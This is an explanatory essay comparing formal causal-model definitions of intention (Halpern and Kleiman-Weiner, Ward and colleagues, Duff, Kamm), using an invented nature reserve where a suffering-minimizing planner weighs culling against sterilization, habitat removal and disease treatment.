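# Formal definitions of intention in causal models, and whether a suffering-minimizing system intends population decline

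## The question, a worked example and the causal-model tools

An agent generally expects its plan to have several effects, and usually only some of them explain why it chose the plan. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Bob who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money. He foresees the loss of the car, but it is not part of why he lit the fire. In this sense, an *intended effect* is part of the agent's reason for choosing its plan, either as an end or as a means to that end. A *foreseen side effect* is one the agent expected but that was not part of its reason.

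Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over how to distinguish intended effects from side effects, and computer scientists have recently tried to define the distinction mathematically. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in terms of causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Ward and colleagues later revised the definition with machine-learning systems in mind. Both versions use the agent's beliefs about causes and effects, and how good or bad it considers each possible outcome, to compute which effects it intends. Whether an effect is intended can matter morally. Under the doctrine of double effect, for instance, an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that it may not cause as an end or a means.

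A planner that tries to minimize total suffering in a population of wild animals is an awkward case for any formal definition of intention. The planner could be a computer program or a committee. Total suffering is the number of animals multiplied by the average suffering of each, so the planner can reduce it by making the animals' lives less painful or by reducing their number. If the second way is easier and the planner kills some of the animals to reduce their number, did it intend their deaths?

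The deaths could reasonably be classified as a means or as a by-product. They look like a means because they are how the population came down. But the planner's aim concerns only suffering, and a smaller population reached without any deaths would have served that aim at least as well, so the deaths look more like a regrettable by-product. The decline in population is no easier to classify. It might be a means to less suffering, or so close to the aim itself that calling it a means sounds odd.

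The puzzle arises even if wild lives are good on balance. The planner counts suffering but not enjoyment, so even an animal with a mostly pleasant life adds some suffering to the total, and removing that animal lowers it. Whether suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature is disputed. In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) argue that net-positive wild lives are at least plausible on the evidence.

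### Why numbers matter so much in the wild

Many species produce far more young than can survive. The advocacy organisation Animal Ethics (2020) explains in *Introduction to wild animal suffering* that if a population stays the same size and its members breed only once, an average of two young from each clutch reach adulthood, one for each parent. The rest die early, whether the clutch had four eggs or four million.

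Hill, Sleboda and Millar (2020), in *Youth in the study of comparative physiology*, reviewed field studies of most major animal groups to find out how early animals die. In almost every case, more than half of the newly born or hatched animals die before sexual maturity. Half of Atlantic cod hatchlings die within five to ten days, and fewer than one in a million becomes an adult. About one spruce budworm in 200 reaches adulthood, and about one northern red-legged frog in 20 reaches metamorphosis. Birds and mammals do better, but only about 13% of great tit hatchlings ever breed, and half of all white-footed mice die at around ten days old, before their eyes have opened. The one exception in the survey is the female wedge-capped capuchin monkey, studied in a protected forest in Venezuela, where 60% of females lived to the age of first reproduction.

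Given these figures, a planner that adds up suffering across individuals would focus more on the young than on the adults. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* argues that almost all of the expected happiness and suffering in nature belongs to small, short-lived animals such as minnows and insects. If that is right, improving lives one at a time looks hopeless for most of these animals, while one adult that does not breed can mean thousands fewer short lives in the total. This explains why such a planner might try to reduce the number of animals. However, Hill and colleagues counted deaths, and that count does not show how much a five-day-old cod larva feels, or whether it feels anything.

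People already reduce wild animal population density, usually for reasons other than reducing suffering. *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* (Eckerström Liedholm, Hecht and Elliott, 2024) discusses doing so through fertility control, and lists culling, hunting, poisoning and trapping as methods that raise the death rate instead. A planner choosing between contraception and a cull would therefore be choosing between options that wildlife managers recognise.

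### The reserve

The example is an invented nature reserve. Left alone, it would hold 1,000 animals of one species over the planning period. The planner can pick one of five plans, and each plan fixes four quantities:

- K, the deaths that the plan adds to those that would happen anyway;
- B, the births that it prevents;
- w, the average suffering of each animal in the population that remains;
- C, the cost of the plan, converted into the same units as suffering (one can think of it as suffering that the same money would have relieved elsewhere).

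The population follows from the first two:

N = max(0, 1000 − K − B)

The maximum is there only to stop the population from falling below zero, and none of the five plans comes near that point. The planner scores each plan with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better:

U = −(wN + 0.5K + C)

The term wN is the total suffering in the remaining population. The term 0.5K is the pain of dying, counted as half a unit for each death the plan adds. Everything inside the brackets is bad, so the planner chooses the plan that brings U closest to zero.

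| Plan | K | B | w | C | N | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1000 | −3000 |
| Treat disease | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 1000 | −2100 |
| Sterilize | 0 | 800 | 3 | 700 | 200 | −1300 |
| Remove habitat | 300 | 500 | 3 | 400 | 200 | −1150 |
| Cull | 800 | 0 | 3 | 50 | 200 | −1050 |

For example, habitat removal kills 300 animals and prevents 500 births, which leaves 1,000 − 300 − 500 = 200 animals. Those 200 suffer 3 units each, for a total of 600. The 300 deaths add 0.5 each, or 150, and the plan's cost adds 400. The sum is 1,150, so U is −1,150.

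The cull beats sterilization because it adds less pain and expense combined for each animal removed. Both plans take 800 animals out of the population. Each death in the cull adds half a unit of pain and a sixteenth of a unit in expenses (50 divided by 800), a little over 0.56 in total. Each birth prevented by sterilization causes no pain but adds 0.875 in expenses. Over 800 animals, the difference comes to 250, which is the entire gap between the two plans.

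Treating disease is the only plan that improves the animals' lives, and it does so for all 1,000 of them, but it ranks fourth. To overtake the cull, it would have to lower w from 3 to below 0.95. The cull ranks higher because the reserve has an easy way to reduce numbers by four fifths and no comparably easy way to reduce pain by two thirds, not because the planner prefers small populations in themselves.

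The order of the last three plans is sensitive to how much suffering each death adds. If each death added more than 0.7 units instead of 0.5, habitat removal would beat the cull, and above 1 unit sterilization would beat them both. The numbers are chosen to distinguish the definitions of intention and are not estimates for a real reserve. Sterilization, habitat removal and culling all lead to a population of 200, with 0, 300 and 800 added deaths respectively. Comparing them holds the decline fixed while the deaths vary, which shows whether a definition conflates the two.

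The table keeps w at 3 even when four fifths of the animals disappear, but in real populations w may change. Eckerström Liedholm and colleagues expect that in many populations the survivors would have more food each and would probably fare better, whereas meerkats or African wild dogs, which hunt and keep watch in groups, might fare worse. They also point out that killing adults can shift a population towards juveniles, which may lower average welfare. If w fell to 2 at the lower density, each of the three plans that shrink the population would gain 200 units and their order would stay the same. A fixed w keeps the arithmetic short and makes little difference to the question of intention.

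### Equations and interventions

The reserve example is already close to a *structural causal model*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes such a model as a set of variables with equations that specify how each variable depends on its immediate causes. Its example is a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected; the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter; and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is any meat on the grill. Variables whose values come from outside the model, like the position of the knob, are *exogenous*, and those whose values come from the equations, like the flame, are *endogenous*.

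One can draw the same information as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. In the reserve, arrows run from the choice of plan to K, B, w and C, and from K and B to N. Arrows also run from N, w, C and K to the utility U. K has its own arrow to U because the pain of dying counts separately. No arrow runs from N to w, which reflects the simplification about density. The arrows never form a loop, so one can start from the plan and work out every other value in order.

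Unlike a table of results, the equations also determine what would happen if someone changed a single variable from outside. Such a change is called an *intervention*. It replaces the variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations as they are. For example, someone might pour kerosene over the grill and light it with a match. The meat then cooks according to the new flame, but the gas knob stays where it was, because the effects of an intervention only run forward along the arrows.

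In the reserve, the one-way rule means that if the planner does nothing and an intervention sets N to 200, K and B are still 0. U is −(3 × 200), or −600. The population of 200 doesn't imply that 800 animals died or were never born, because the intervention changes N without changing its causes. No actual process needs to be able to bring this about. The encyclopedia mentions the philosopher David Lewis's suggestion to think of such a change as a minor miracle.

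Now suppose that the planner does nothing and that the intervention sets K to 800 instead. Deaths lie upstream of population size, so this time N does change, to 200, and the pain of dying counts as well. This gives U = −(600 + 400) = −1000. Fixing the deaths therefore has a different result from fixing the population, even though the population ends up at 200 in both cases. The definitions of intention use interventions like these to determine which plan the agent would prefer if a particular effect were settled in advance.

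### Adding an agent

To represent what an agent would prefer, a model must include the agent's choices and how it values the outcomes. Ward and colleagues use a *structural causal influence model*, which is a structural causal model with decision and utility variables added. The agent sets the decision variable, which here is the choice among the five plans. The utility variables measure how well things turn out for the agent, and the reserve example has only one, U.

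Agents are rarely certain what their plans will do, so both definitions use *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent the uncertainty as a probability distribution over causal models and over the values of the outside variables, since an agent may be unsure both how the world works and what state it is in. If the disease treatment had an even chance of working, w would be 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the plan's expected utility would be −2600, halfway between −2100 and −3100. In the table, every plan has a certain result, so its expected utility equals its utility.

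Ward and colleagues point out that such a model can describe either the world or what the agent believes about the world, and that intentions depend on the beliefs. An agent that had no idea its plan would kill anything could hardly intend the deaths. The reserve's planner knows all the numbers in the table, so here the two descriptions match.

We can classify some of the cull's effects without a formal definition of intention. Lower total suffering is the end. The expense of 50 units is plainly a side effect, because the planner foresees and accepts it but would prefer to avoid it. The pain of dying, 400 units in all, seems to be a side effect for much the same reason.

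The deaths themselves are a harder case, because the graph connects K to U by two routes. Through the direct arrow, which represents the pain, the 800 deaths make the outcome worse by 400. Through N, they reduce the population from 1,000 to 200, which makes the outcome better by 2,400. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that must acquire beans and operate the espresso machine to fetch coffee. On their account, the robot intends these steps, although it wants them only for the sake of the coffee. The deaths in the planner's cull resemble these steps in that the cull reduces the population through them. But the planner would prefer the same small population without the deaths, and two of the other plans on its list reach exactly that population with fewer deaths or none.

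## The plain counterfactual test of intention and where it fails

A natural way to test whether the planner intended the deaths is to ask whether it would still have chosen the cull if the cull had made no difference to whether the deaths occurred. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from a test of this kind and then refine it. A plan can make no difference to an effect either because the effect would happen whatever the agent did or because the plan would fail to produce it, and each case gives a version of the test.

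In the *guarantee test*, we suppose that the effect is certain to occur anyway. In the *removal test*, we suppose that the plan would not produce the effect. In either test, the agent intended the effect if it would no longer prefer its plan under that supposition.

### Both tests on the cull

Suppose the planner can only cull or do nothing. As things stand, the cull scores −1050 and doing nothing scores −3000.

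For the guarantee test, suppose a hard winter is certain to kill 800 animals, as painfully as the cull would. Doing nothing now leaves 200 animals and scores −1000. The cull scores −1050, because it adds a 50-unit penalty for deaths that would happen anyway. The planner therefore chooses not to cull, and by this test that means it intended the deaths.

For the removal test, imagine that the marksmen miss every shot. The planner has spent its 50 units, but all 1,000 animals are still alive and suffering, so the cull scores −3050. That is worse than doing nothing, so the planner drops the plan, which means that by this test too it intended the deaths.

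Both tests also give the sensible answer that the planner did not intend the obvious side effects, the expense and the pain of dying. If it had to spend the 50 units anyway, doing nothing would score −3050 and it would still cull. If the cull were free, culling would score −1000 and the planner would still choose it. Likewise, it would still cull if 400 units of pain were going to occur in any case, or if the cull were painless.

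### What one holds fixed

The result of the removal test depends on what we assume happens to the animals that survive. The score of −3050 assumes that the animals the marksmen miss stay in the reserve and go on suffering. But one could also imagine that the 800 animals survive and total suffering falls anyway, perhaps because they wander off to a place where they do not suffer. The cull then scores −(600 + 0 + 50), or −650, which is better than its original score. The planner keeps the plan, so by this version of the test it did not intend the deaths.

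In the causal model, the two versions are different interventions. The first sets the deaths to zero and lets the population follow from its equation, which gives −3050. The second also fixes the population at 200, which gives −650. The question "would it still cull if the animals didn't die?" could describe either intervention, and both answers accurately reflect the planner's preferences. Philosophers raise a similar worry about a terror bomber who needs civilians only to seem dead until the war is over.

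The guarantee test has the same gap. If 800 animals were certain to die but newcomers replaced them all, doing nothing would score −3400, and the planner would still cull. To apply either test, we must first decide which consequences of the deaths to assume along with the deaths themselves.

### Duff's test of failure

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff proposes the "test of failure". If an agent's action would have failed had an expected effect not occurred, the agent intended that effect. This closely resembles the removal test, but it concerns what the agent would count as success rather than which plan it would choose.

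Duff applies the test to Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his Fenian friends escape. The explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby, and a court convicted him of murder. Duff argues that Barrett did not intend to kill them, even if he was sure people would die. The bombing would have failed if the wall had stayed up, but not if nobody had died.

The test seems to go wrong when an agent gets what it wants by luck. In the chapter *Intention in Action*, Duff discusses a man who writes to Pat for money, pretending to be a poor widow. Pat sees through the letter but sends him money anyway. He gets what he wanted without deceiving her, so the test seems to imply that he never intended to deceive her, which is absurd. Duff replies that one must apply the test using the agent's beliefs at the time of acting. The man believed he would get the money only if the letter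 deceived Pat, so he expected his plan to fail if she saw through it.

This helps with the cull, because the version of the removal test that gave −650 has the same structure as the begging letter, in which the end arrives without the means. But the planner believes that the cull will reduce the population only by killing animals, so on Duff's approach the relevant score is −3050 and the planner intended the deaths. If the planner had seriously expected that the gunfire might drive the animals out instead, Duff would give it the more complicated intention of reducing the population either by killing animals or by driving them away.

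An agent without beliefs about consequences is harder to assess. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, consider programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, but have no model for predicting what an action will do, and so cannot expect it to fail. For programs with a value function, which estimates future reward, Ashton and Franklin suggest a test based on disappointment. They leave the details open, but presumably the program was aiming at an effect if the estimate drops when the effect fails to appear.

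### More than one reason

Both plain tests fail when an agent has several reasons for the same plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with an example in which Louis plans to bomb a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. At first, Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies, gains nothing if Sibella dies, and loses 200 if he goes to jail. The plain test works here. Louis would not plant the bomb if it did not affect whether Rufus died, but he would plant it if it did not affect whether Sibella died, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

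Now suppose that Louis wants them both dead and gains 50 units from each death. If the bomb made no difference to Rufus, because he was about to die of a heart attack or was wearing a bomb-proof vest, Louis would still gain from Sibella's death. He would therefore plant the bomb as long as he put his chance of going to jail below one in four. The same reasoning applies to Sibella. By the plain test, Louis intends to kill neither of them, although he wants both deaths and is planting the bomb to cause them.

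The same result occurs in the reserve if hunters buy licences for the cull, worth 2,000 units to the planner whether or not the hunters hit an animal. The cull then scores −1050 + 2000 = 950. The planner has two reasons for it, the smaller population and the income, and either would be enough. The table shows the effect of guaranteeing each one.

| Guaranteed in any case | Do nothing | Licensed cull | Planner's choice |
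|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3000 | 950 | Cull |
| Population of 200 | −600 | 950 | Cull |
| Income of 2,000 | −1000 | 950 | Cull |
| Population and income | 1400 | 950 | Do nothing |

The planner gives up the cull only if it is guaranteed both the small population and the money, so by the guarantee test it intended neither. The removal test also fails to identify either as intended. If the population stayed at 1,000 despite the deaths, the licensed cull would score −1450, and without the income it would score −1050. Both scores are still better than −3000.

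The deaths also fail the test. If 800 animals were going to die anyway, doing nothing would score −1000, and the planner would still cull for the sake of the licences. Before the hunters arrived, the planner intended the deaths according to both tests. Now it apparently does not, although it still reduces the population by killing animals.

The verdict even depends on the price of the licences. If they brought in 400 units, the cull would score −650, and the planner would give it up for a guaranteed population of 200, which scores −600. Under the test, it would then count as intending the decline. If they brought in 500, the cull would score −550, so the planner would keep it and would not count as intending the decline. The planner gives suffering the same weight in both cases, which suggests that the test is at fault.

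*Intention in Action* gives the example of someone who returns a lost wallet hoping for a reward, but who would return it even without one because it belongs to somebody else. Duff says that the person's full aim is to get the reward or to return lost property, and that they would not go ahead if they expected to do neither. Similarly, one could describe the planner's aim as "less suffering or more income". That description is accurate, but writing it requires already knowing both reasons, which the test was supposed to help us find. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's repair is to guarantee several effects at once and look for a minimal set, where guaranteeing all the effects in the set removes the reason for the plan but guaranteeing only some of them does not.

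### Kamm on acts with a military aim

The philosopher Frances Kamm takes a different approach to the problem of several reasons in *Intention and Genocide* (2025). Her subject is the closest human parallel to an intended population decline. The UN Genocide Convention applies when people act with intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". An attack may destroy part of such a group and also serve a military aim, and Kamm considers how one could tell whether the attackers intended the destruction as well. She uses hypothetical cases and does not judge any real conflict.

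On Kamm's reading, the Convention covers destruction intended only as a means to something else. A government that destroys an ethnic group only because it needs to do so to be popular enough to win an election still intends to destroy the group. If the same reasoning applies to the reserve, the planner can intend the decline even though it aims for a smaller population only to reduce suffering.

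Kamm's Counterfactual Test is a removal test with a lower threshold. An agent intends an effect if, were the act not to have that effect, the agent would have at least *some* reason to drop the act or switch to another that does have it. The agent may still go ahead for other reasons. For example, suppose a state is about to bomb enemy combatants and expects to harm civilians, but then learns that no civilians will be harmed. If this gives it a reason to call off the attack, or to choose another target that is no more useful militarily but would harm civilians, it intended the harm.

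The lower threshold gives a better answer about the licensed cull. If the population did not fall, the cull would be worth 2,400 units less to the planner, and without the licences it would be worth 2,000 less. Each loss is some reason against the cull, so by this threshold the planner intended both the decline and the income. Duff's wording also fits this threshold, since he writes that the absence of an intended effect makes an action "at least" a partial failure.

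However, the lower threshold may count too much as intended if one reads an agent's reasons directly from its utility function. Duff imagines a teacher who fails an essay because it deserves to fail, and who is also pleased that the grade will hurt the student. If the teacher's utility function gives the hurt any positive value, removing the hurt makes the plan slightly worse, so the teacher seems to have intended it. Kamm can avoid this result because her test concerns the agent's reasons, not everything the agent would enjoy, but only if there is some way other than the utility function to tell the two apart.

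It is difficult to find out what a state's reasons were. Kamm suggests looking at a series of decisions. Attackers might repeatedly choose operations that were likely to destroy the group over ones that were unlikely to, even though the chosen operations were no more effective militarily. Records of their deliberations could also help, for instance if they show that someone objected to an operation because it would probably leave the group intact.

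Choices of this kind would not expose the reserve's planner, because it never prefers a plan for its extra deaths. If sterilization lowered its score by 400 units instead of 700, sterilization would score −1000, and the planner would switch to it from the cull. Comparing equally effective plans can reveal an agent with a separate aim that the deaths serve, but it can miss one that kills because killing is the means with the smallest penalty for achieving its only aim.

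### Because of an effect, or in order to produce it

Kamm also thinks that the Counterfactual Test can wrongly classify an effect as intended. In her example, a state plans to bomb a military facility and foresees that civilians will die. The community would normally rebuild the facility quickly, making the bombing pointless, but grief over the deaths will prevent this. The state would call off the bombing if it learned that no civilians would die, so the test implies that it intended the deaths.

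Kamm rejects this verdict. In her view, the state bombs *because* the deaths will occur, but not *in order to* cause them. She compares this with a person who decides to go on living because they will not be in pain. Freedom from pain is a condition of the decision, but it isn't what the person is living for. In the bombing, destroying the facility is the military success, and the grief only helps to sustain it.

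Kamm adds a second test to separate the two cases. Suppose the bombs destroy the facility but the civilians unexpectedly survive. Would the attackers do something extra to kill them if it were easy, risk-free and undetectable? Kamm argues that they would if they had intended the deaths, so if they would do nothing more, they did not intend them, even though they would not have bombed without expecting the civilians to die.

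The guarantee test appears to give Kamm's answer without this extra step. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the state would still have to bomb the facility to destroy it, so it did not intend the deaths. But the same reasoning wrongly implies that the state did not intend to destroy the facility either. Suppose an earthquake were certain to destroy the facility without killing anyone, and the community would soon rebuild it. A state that cared only about keeping the facility out of action would still have a reason to bomb, because the resulting grief would prevent rebuilding. If both the destruction and the deaths were guaranteed, that reason would disappear. A definition based on minimal sets would therefore count the deaths as intended, which is the verdict Kamm wants to avoid.

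Kamm's extra step works best for agents who will rely on a death but would not go out of their way to cause it. Even then, it may not reveal what they intended. A commander could count on civilian deaths when ordering the bombing and still be unwilling to have the survivors shot. The reserve's planner, by contrast, would accept any extra killing that raised its score, including killing that merely stopped a reduced population from recovering. If the marksmen missed and someone offered to kill the 800 animals free of charge, it would accept, because its score would rise from −3050 to −1050. Kamm's distinction between "because of" and "in order to" is hard to draw for an agent like this, unless its objective penalizes killing as such.

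Kamm also doubts that intention should decide whether an act is a crime. She imagines soldiers who need to bomb enemy combatants to defend their country. The bombing will cause proportionate civilian deaths. The soldiers are too lazy to do it until they realize that it will eliminate a large part of an ethnic group, which then becomes their only aim. Kamm argues that the bombing is still permissible and should not be a crime, although the soldiers deserve criticism for their reasons. She would revise the Convention so that it does not criminalize acts that other factors justify. If an act is already wrong for another reason, such as disproportionate harm to civilians, she thinks a genocidal intention might make it more seriously wrong.

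## Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition applied to a cull

The idea of a smallest set of effects on which a choice depends comes from research into how people judge one another. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) asked how an observer who sees only what someone did can infer what that person intended, and how this affects whether the observer finds the act permissible.

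They used *influence diagrams*, graphs with decision nodes for the agent's choices, state nodes for what happens and utility nodes for how much the agent values it. One first finds the agent's best *policy*, a rule that gives its decision for each thing it may observe. One then identifies which parts of the best outcome the agent can foresee from that policy the choice depends on. The agent's intention is a smallest set of nodes whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy.

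Their main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Saving the five is worth 5 units and the one death is worth -1. The agent would leave the switch alone without the nodes for the five, but would still throw it without the nodes for the one. The agent therefore intends to save the five but not to kill the one.

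It is not entirely clear what removing a node means. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds the wording ambiguous and reads it as preventing the node from taking the value the agent foresees, which resembles the removal test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same method as fixing the nodes, which makes it a guarantee test. The planner would give up a plain cull under either test, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own definition uses only the guarantee test.

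### How well the model matched people's judgments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed them 11 versions of the side-track story, in which a man named Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, and at least one track always held a single person. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill whoever was on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill whoever was on the main track. They also indicated on a slider whether they thought he valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

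In every version, people were more likely to think Hank intended to save people than to kill them. They most often thought he intended to kill when throwing the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when his brother was on the side track.

The model starts with probabilities for Hank's possible motives and updates them once he throws the switch. The initial probabilities include a 10% chance that he wants to kill as many people as possible and a 55% chance that he puts loved ones first, in which case his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers. To predict whether people will find the act permissible, the model gives 80% of the weight to the inferred intention to harm and 20% to the difference between lives saved and lives lost. The predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five still reached 0.95.

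This is a close fit, but the experiment has little relevance to the reserve. All 11 versions used the side track, where nobody's death helps to save anyone, so participants were mostly inferring whom Hank cared about. For cases where a harm might be a means, such as the loop version of the trolley problem, the researchers checked only that the model's predictions matched the direction of earlier findings.

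### The three definitions

The 2018 paper replaces influence diagrams with causal models and gives separate definitions of intending an action, intending to affect a variable, and intending to bring about a particular value of that variable. EU(a) is the expected utility of action a.

An agent *intended an action* a if it performed a, had at least one other option, and had no option with a higher expected utility:

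EU(a) ≥ EU(a′) for every available action a′

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require that an agent have another option for its action to be intended, and they use this requirement to handle a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. They argue that he had no alternative at that moment, so he did not let go intentionally. The reserve's planner has five options and the cull scores highest, so the planner intends the cull.

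An agent can intend an action without intending all its effects, which is why there is a second definition. It compares the action with a *reference set* of alternatives, written REF(a), which never includes a itself. Let EU(a′; X as under a) be the expected utility of doing a′ while an intervention gives the variables in X the values they would have had under a. The agent *intends to affect* the variables O by doing a if some set O′ contains O and meets two conditions:

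(a) EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; O′ as under a) for at least one a′ in REF(a)

(b) EU(a) > EU(a′; X as under a) for every a′ in REF(a) and every X that contains some but not all of O′, or nothing at all

Condition (a) applies the guarantee test to a whole set of effects. If everything in O′ is guaranteed, some alternative is at least as good for the agent as its original plan. Condition (b) makes O′ a *minimal set*, because the agent would still prefer its plan if anything less than all of O′ were guaranteed. Since X can be empty, the agent must also prefer its plan to every reference alternative when nothing is guaranteed.

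The definition uses the larger set O′ to handle agents who have several reasons to act. If Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, only guaranteeing both deaths would stop him, so he intends both. If he wants only Rufus dead, guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough to stop him, so minimality excludes Sibella's death from O′.

The same method corrects the verdict on the licensed cull. The planner would give up the cull if it were guaranteed both the income and the small population. It would also give up the cull if it were guaranteed both the income and the deaths, because doing nothing would then score 1000 and the cull 950. Guaranteeing only one of these three effects would not be enough, so the planner intends all three. The price of the licences no longer affects whether it intends the deaths or the decline.

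The third definition is needed because an agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient survives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it. An agent *intends to bring about* the value o of O if it intends to affect O, if o is possible under its action, and if no other possible value is better:

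EU(O ← o) ≥ EU(O ← o\*) for every value o\* that is possible under a

Here the arrow means that an intervention sets O to that value. In the reserve, each plan's result is certain, so this condition adds nothing. If the planner intends to affect K by culling, it intends 800 deaths. If the cull might kill either 600 animals, scoring −1550, or 800, scoring −1050, the planner would intend 800 deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when the best result is unlikely, as when someone buys a lottery ticket. Ward and colleagues object more generally to requiring the best possible value.

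### The cull compared with doing nothing

Under the second definition, with doing nothing as the only alternative in the reference set, the planner intends both the decline and the deaths. As before, doing nothing scores −600 with the population fixed at 200 and −1000 with the deaths fixed at 800. Both scores are higher than the cull's −1050, so the decline and the deaths each form a minimal set by themselves.

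The pain of dying can have its own variable, equal to 0.5K. The guarantee test showed that the pain alone does not explain the planner's choice, and it cannot belong to a larger minimal set either. If the set fixes the deaths, adding the pain has no effect; otherwise, adding it makes doing nothing worse, so any set that works with the pain would also work without it. The same is true of the 50-unit expense.

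All these verdicts rely on the planner having preferences about situations that no plan can produce. The score of −600 is for a reserve where 800 animals are gone although none died and nobody prevented their births. Ashton raises this problem using the example of a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance money. The calculation requires the value he would place on a payout without an explosion, and it may not make sense to ask for that value. In the reserve example, the formula for U covers every combination of values, but an agent without such a formula may have no settled preference about a population that shrinks without a cause.

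Habitat removal shows what the definition adds. Suppose the law forbids culling, so the planner's best option is to remove habitat, which kills 300 animals, prevents 500 births and scores −1150. We again compare removing habitat with doing nothing.

| Guaranteed effects | Population if the planner does nothing | Score of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 300 deaths | 700 | −2250 |
| 500 prevented births | 500 | −1500 |
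| Both | 200 | −750 |

The planner would still remove habitat if only the deaths or only the prevented births were guaranteed, but it would do nothing if both were. Under the plain test, it would therefore intend neither, even though these are the only ways its plan reduces the population. Under the 2018 definition, the two effects form a minimal set, and the planner intends both.

### Which alternatives belong in the comparison

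The choice of reference set can reverse the verdict. The next table gives the score of each alternative when an intervention fixes one effect at the value it has under the cull. If any alternative in the reference set reaches −1050 or better, the planner intends to affect that variable.

| Fixed as under the cull | Do nothing | Treat disease | Sterilize | Remove habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3000 | −2100 | −1300 | −1150 |
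| Deaths (K = 800) | −1000 | −900 | −1100 | −800 |
| Population (N = 200) | −600 | −500 | −1300 | −1150 |
| Pain of dying (400) | −3400 | −2500 | −1700 | −1400 |
| Cost (C = 50) | −3050 | −2050 | −650 | −800 |

Suppose sterilization is the only alternative in the reference set. Fixing the population makes no difference, because sterilization already leaves 200 animals. Fixing the deaths adds them to the 800 prevented births and leaves no animals, but the pain and the cost of sterilizing still bring the score to −1100. Only fixing the cost at 50 makes sterilization better than the cull. No larger combination is minimal, so by this definition the planner intends only to save money. It does not intend the deaths or the decline, even though it kills 800 animals to shrink the population.

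Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar example in which a man chooses between two jobs. Both pay $1,000, which is worth 5 units of utility to him. The first would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3 units, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. Working lowers his utility by 1 unit in either job, and he takes the first. If the reference set contains only staying unemployed, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If it contains only the second job, which people might have expected him to take, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would earn the money at either job.

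This makes sense if each reference set corresponds to a different question. "Why that job?" and "why work at all?" have different answers, and saving money is a good answer to "why cull instead of sterilizing?" But it doesn't tell us whether the planner meant to kill the animals. Anyone who wanted to avoid the conclusion that the planner meant to kill them could do so by choosing sterilization as the comparison.

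Another of their examples suggests that the reference set should include both the default option and a morally better one. An agent can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 units and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 unit for any rescue. Saving George scores 9 and saving Tom and Jim scores 8.5, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, he intends to spare his shoes as well, which seems right.

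We can likewise compare the cull with both doing nothing and sterilizing. The planner then intends the deaths, the smaller population and the saving, which seems the most accurate description of its reasons. If guaranteeing an effect alone was already enough to meet condition (a), adding an alternative cannot stop that effect from being intended, provided the agent still prefers its plan to the new alternative. This is because the new alternative can only create another way to meet the condition.

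This protection does not extend to effects that are intended only together. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a philanthropist named Daniel gains 1 unit for each school or clinic he supports and loses 1 for the overhead of running a programme. Program 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a score of 8. Program 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a score of 6. When the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics, because guaranteeing either alone would not make him give up Program 1. When the set also contains Program 2, guaranteeing the 5 schools is enough to make him switch to it, since he would then get 5 schools and 5 clinics, but guaranteeing the 4 clinics is not enough. The schools now form a minimal set by themselves, and Daniel apparently no longer intends to support clinics.

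When culling is forbidden and the planner removes habitat instead, its intentions again depend on the reference set, even though its beliefs, preferences and plan stay the same. Compared with doing nothing, it intends both the 300 deaths and the 500 prevented births. If we add sterilization to the reference set, the planner no longer intends the prevented births, because guaranteeing the 300 deaths is enough to make it switch to sterilization, which would then score −850. If we also add disease treatment, it intends them again, because treating the animals with the 500 births already prevented would score −1100, which beats habitat removal's −1150.

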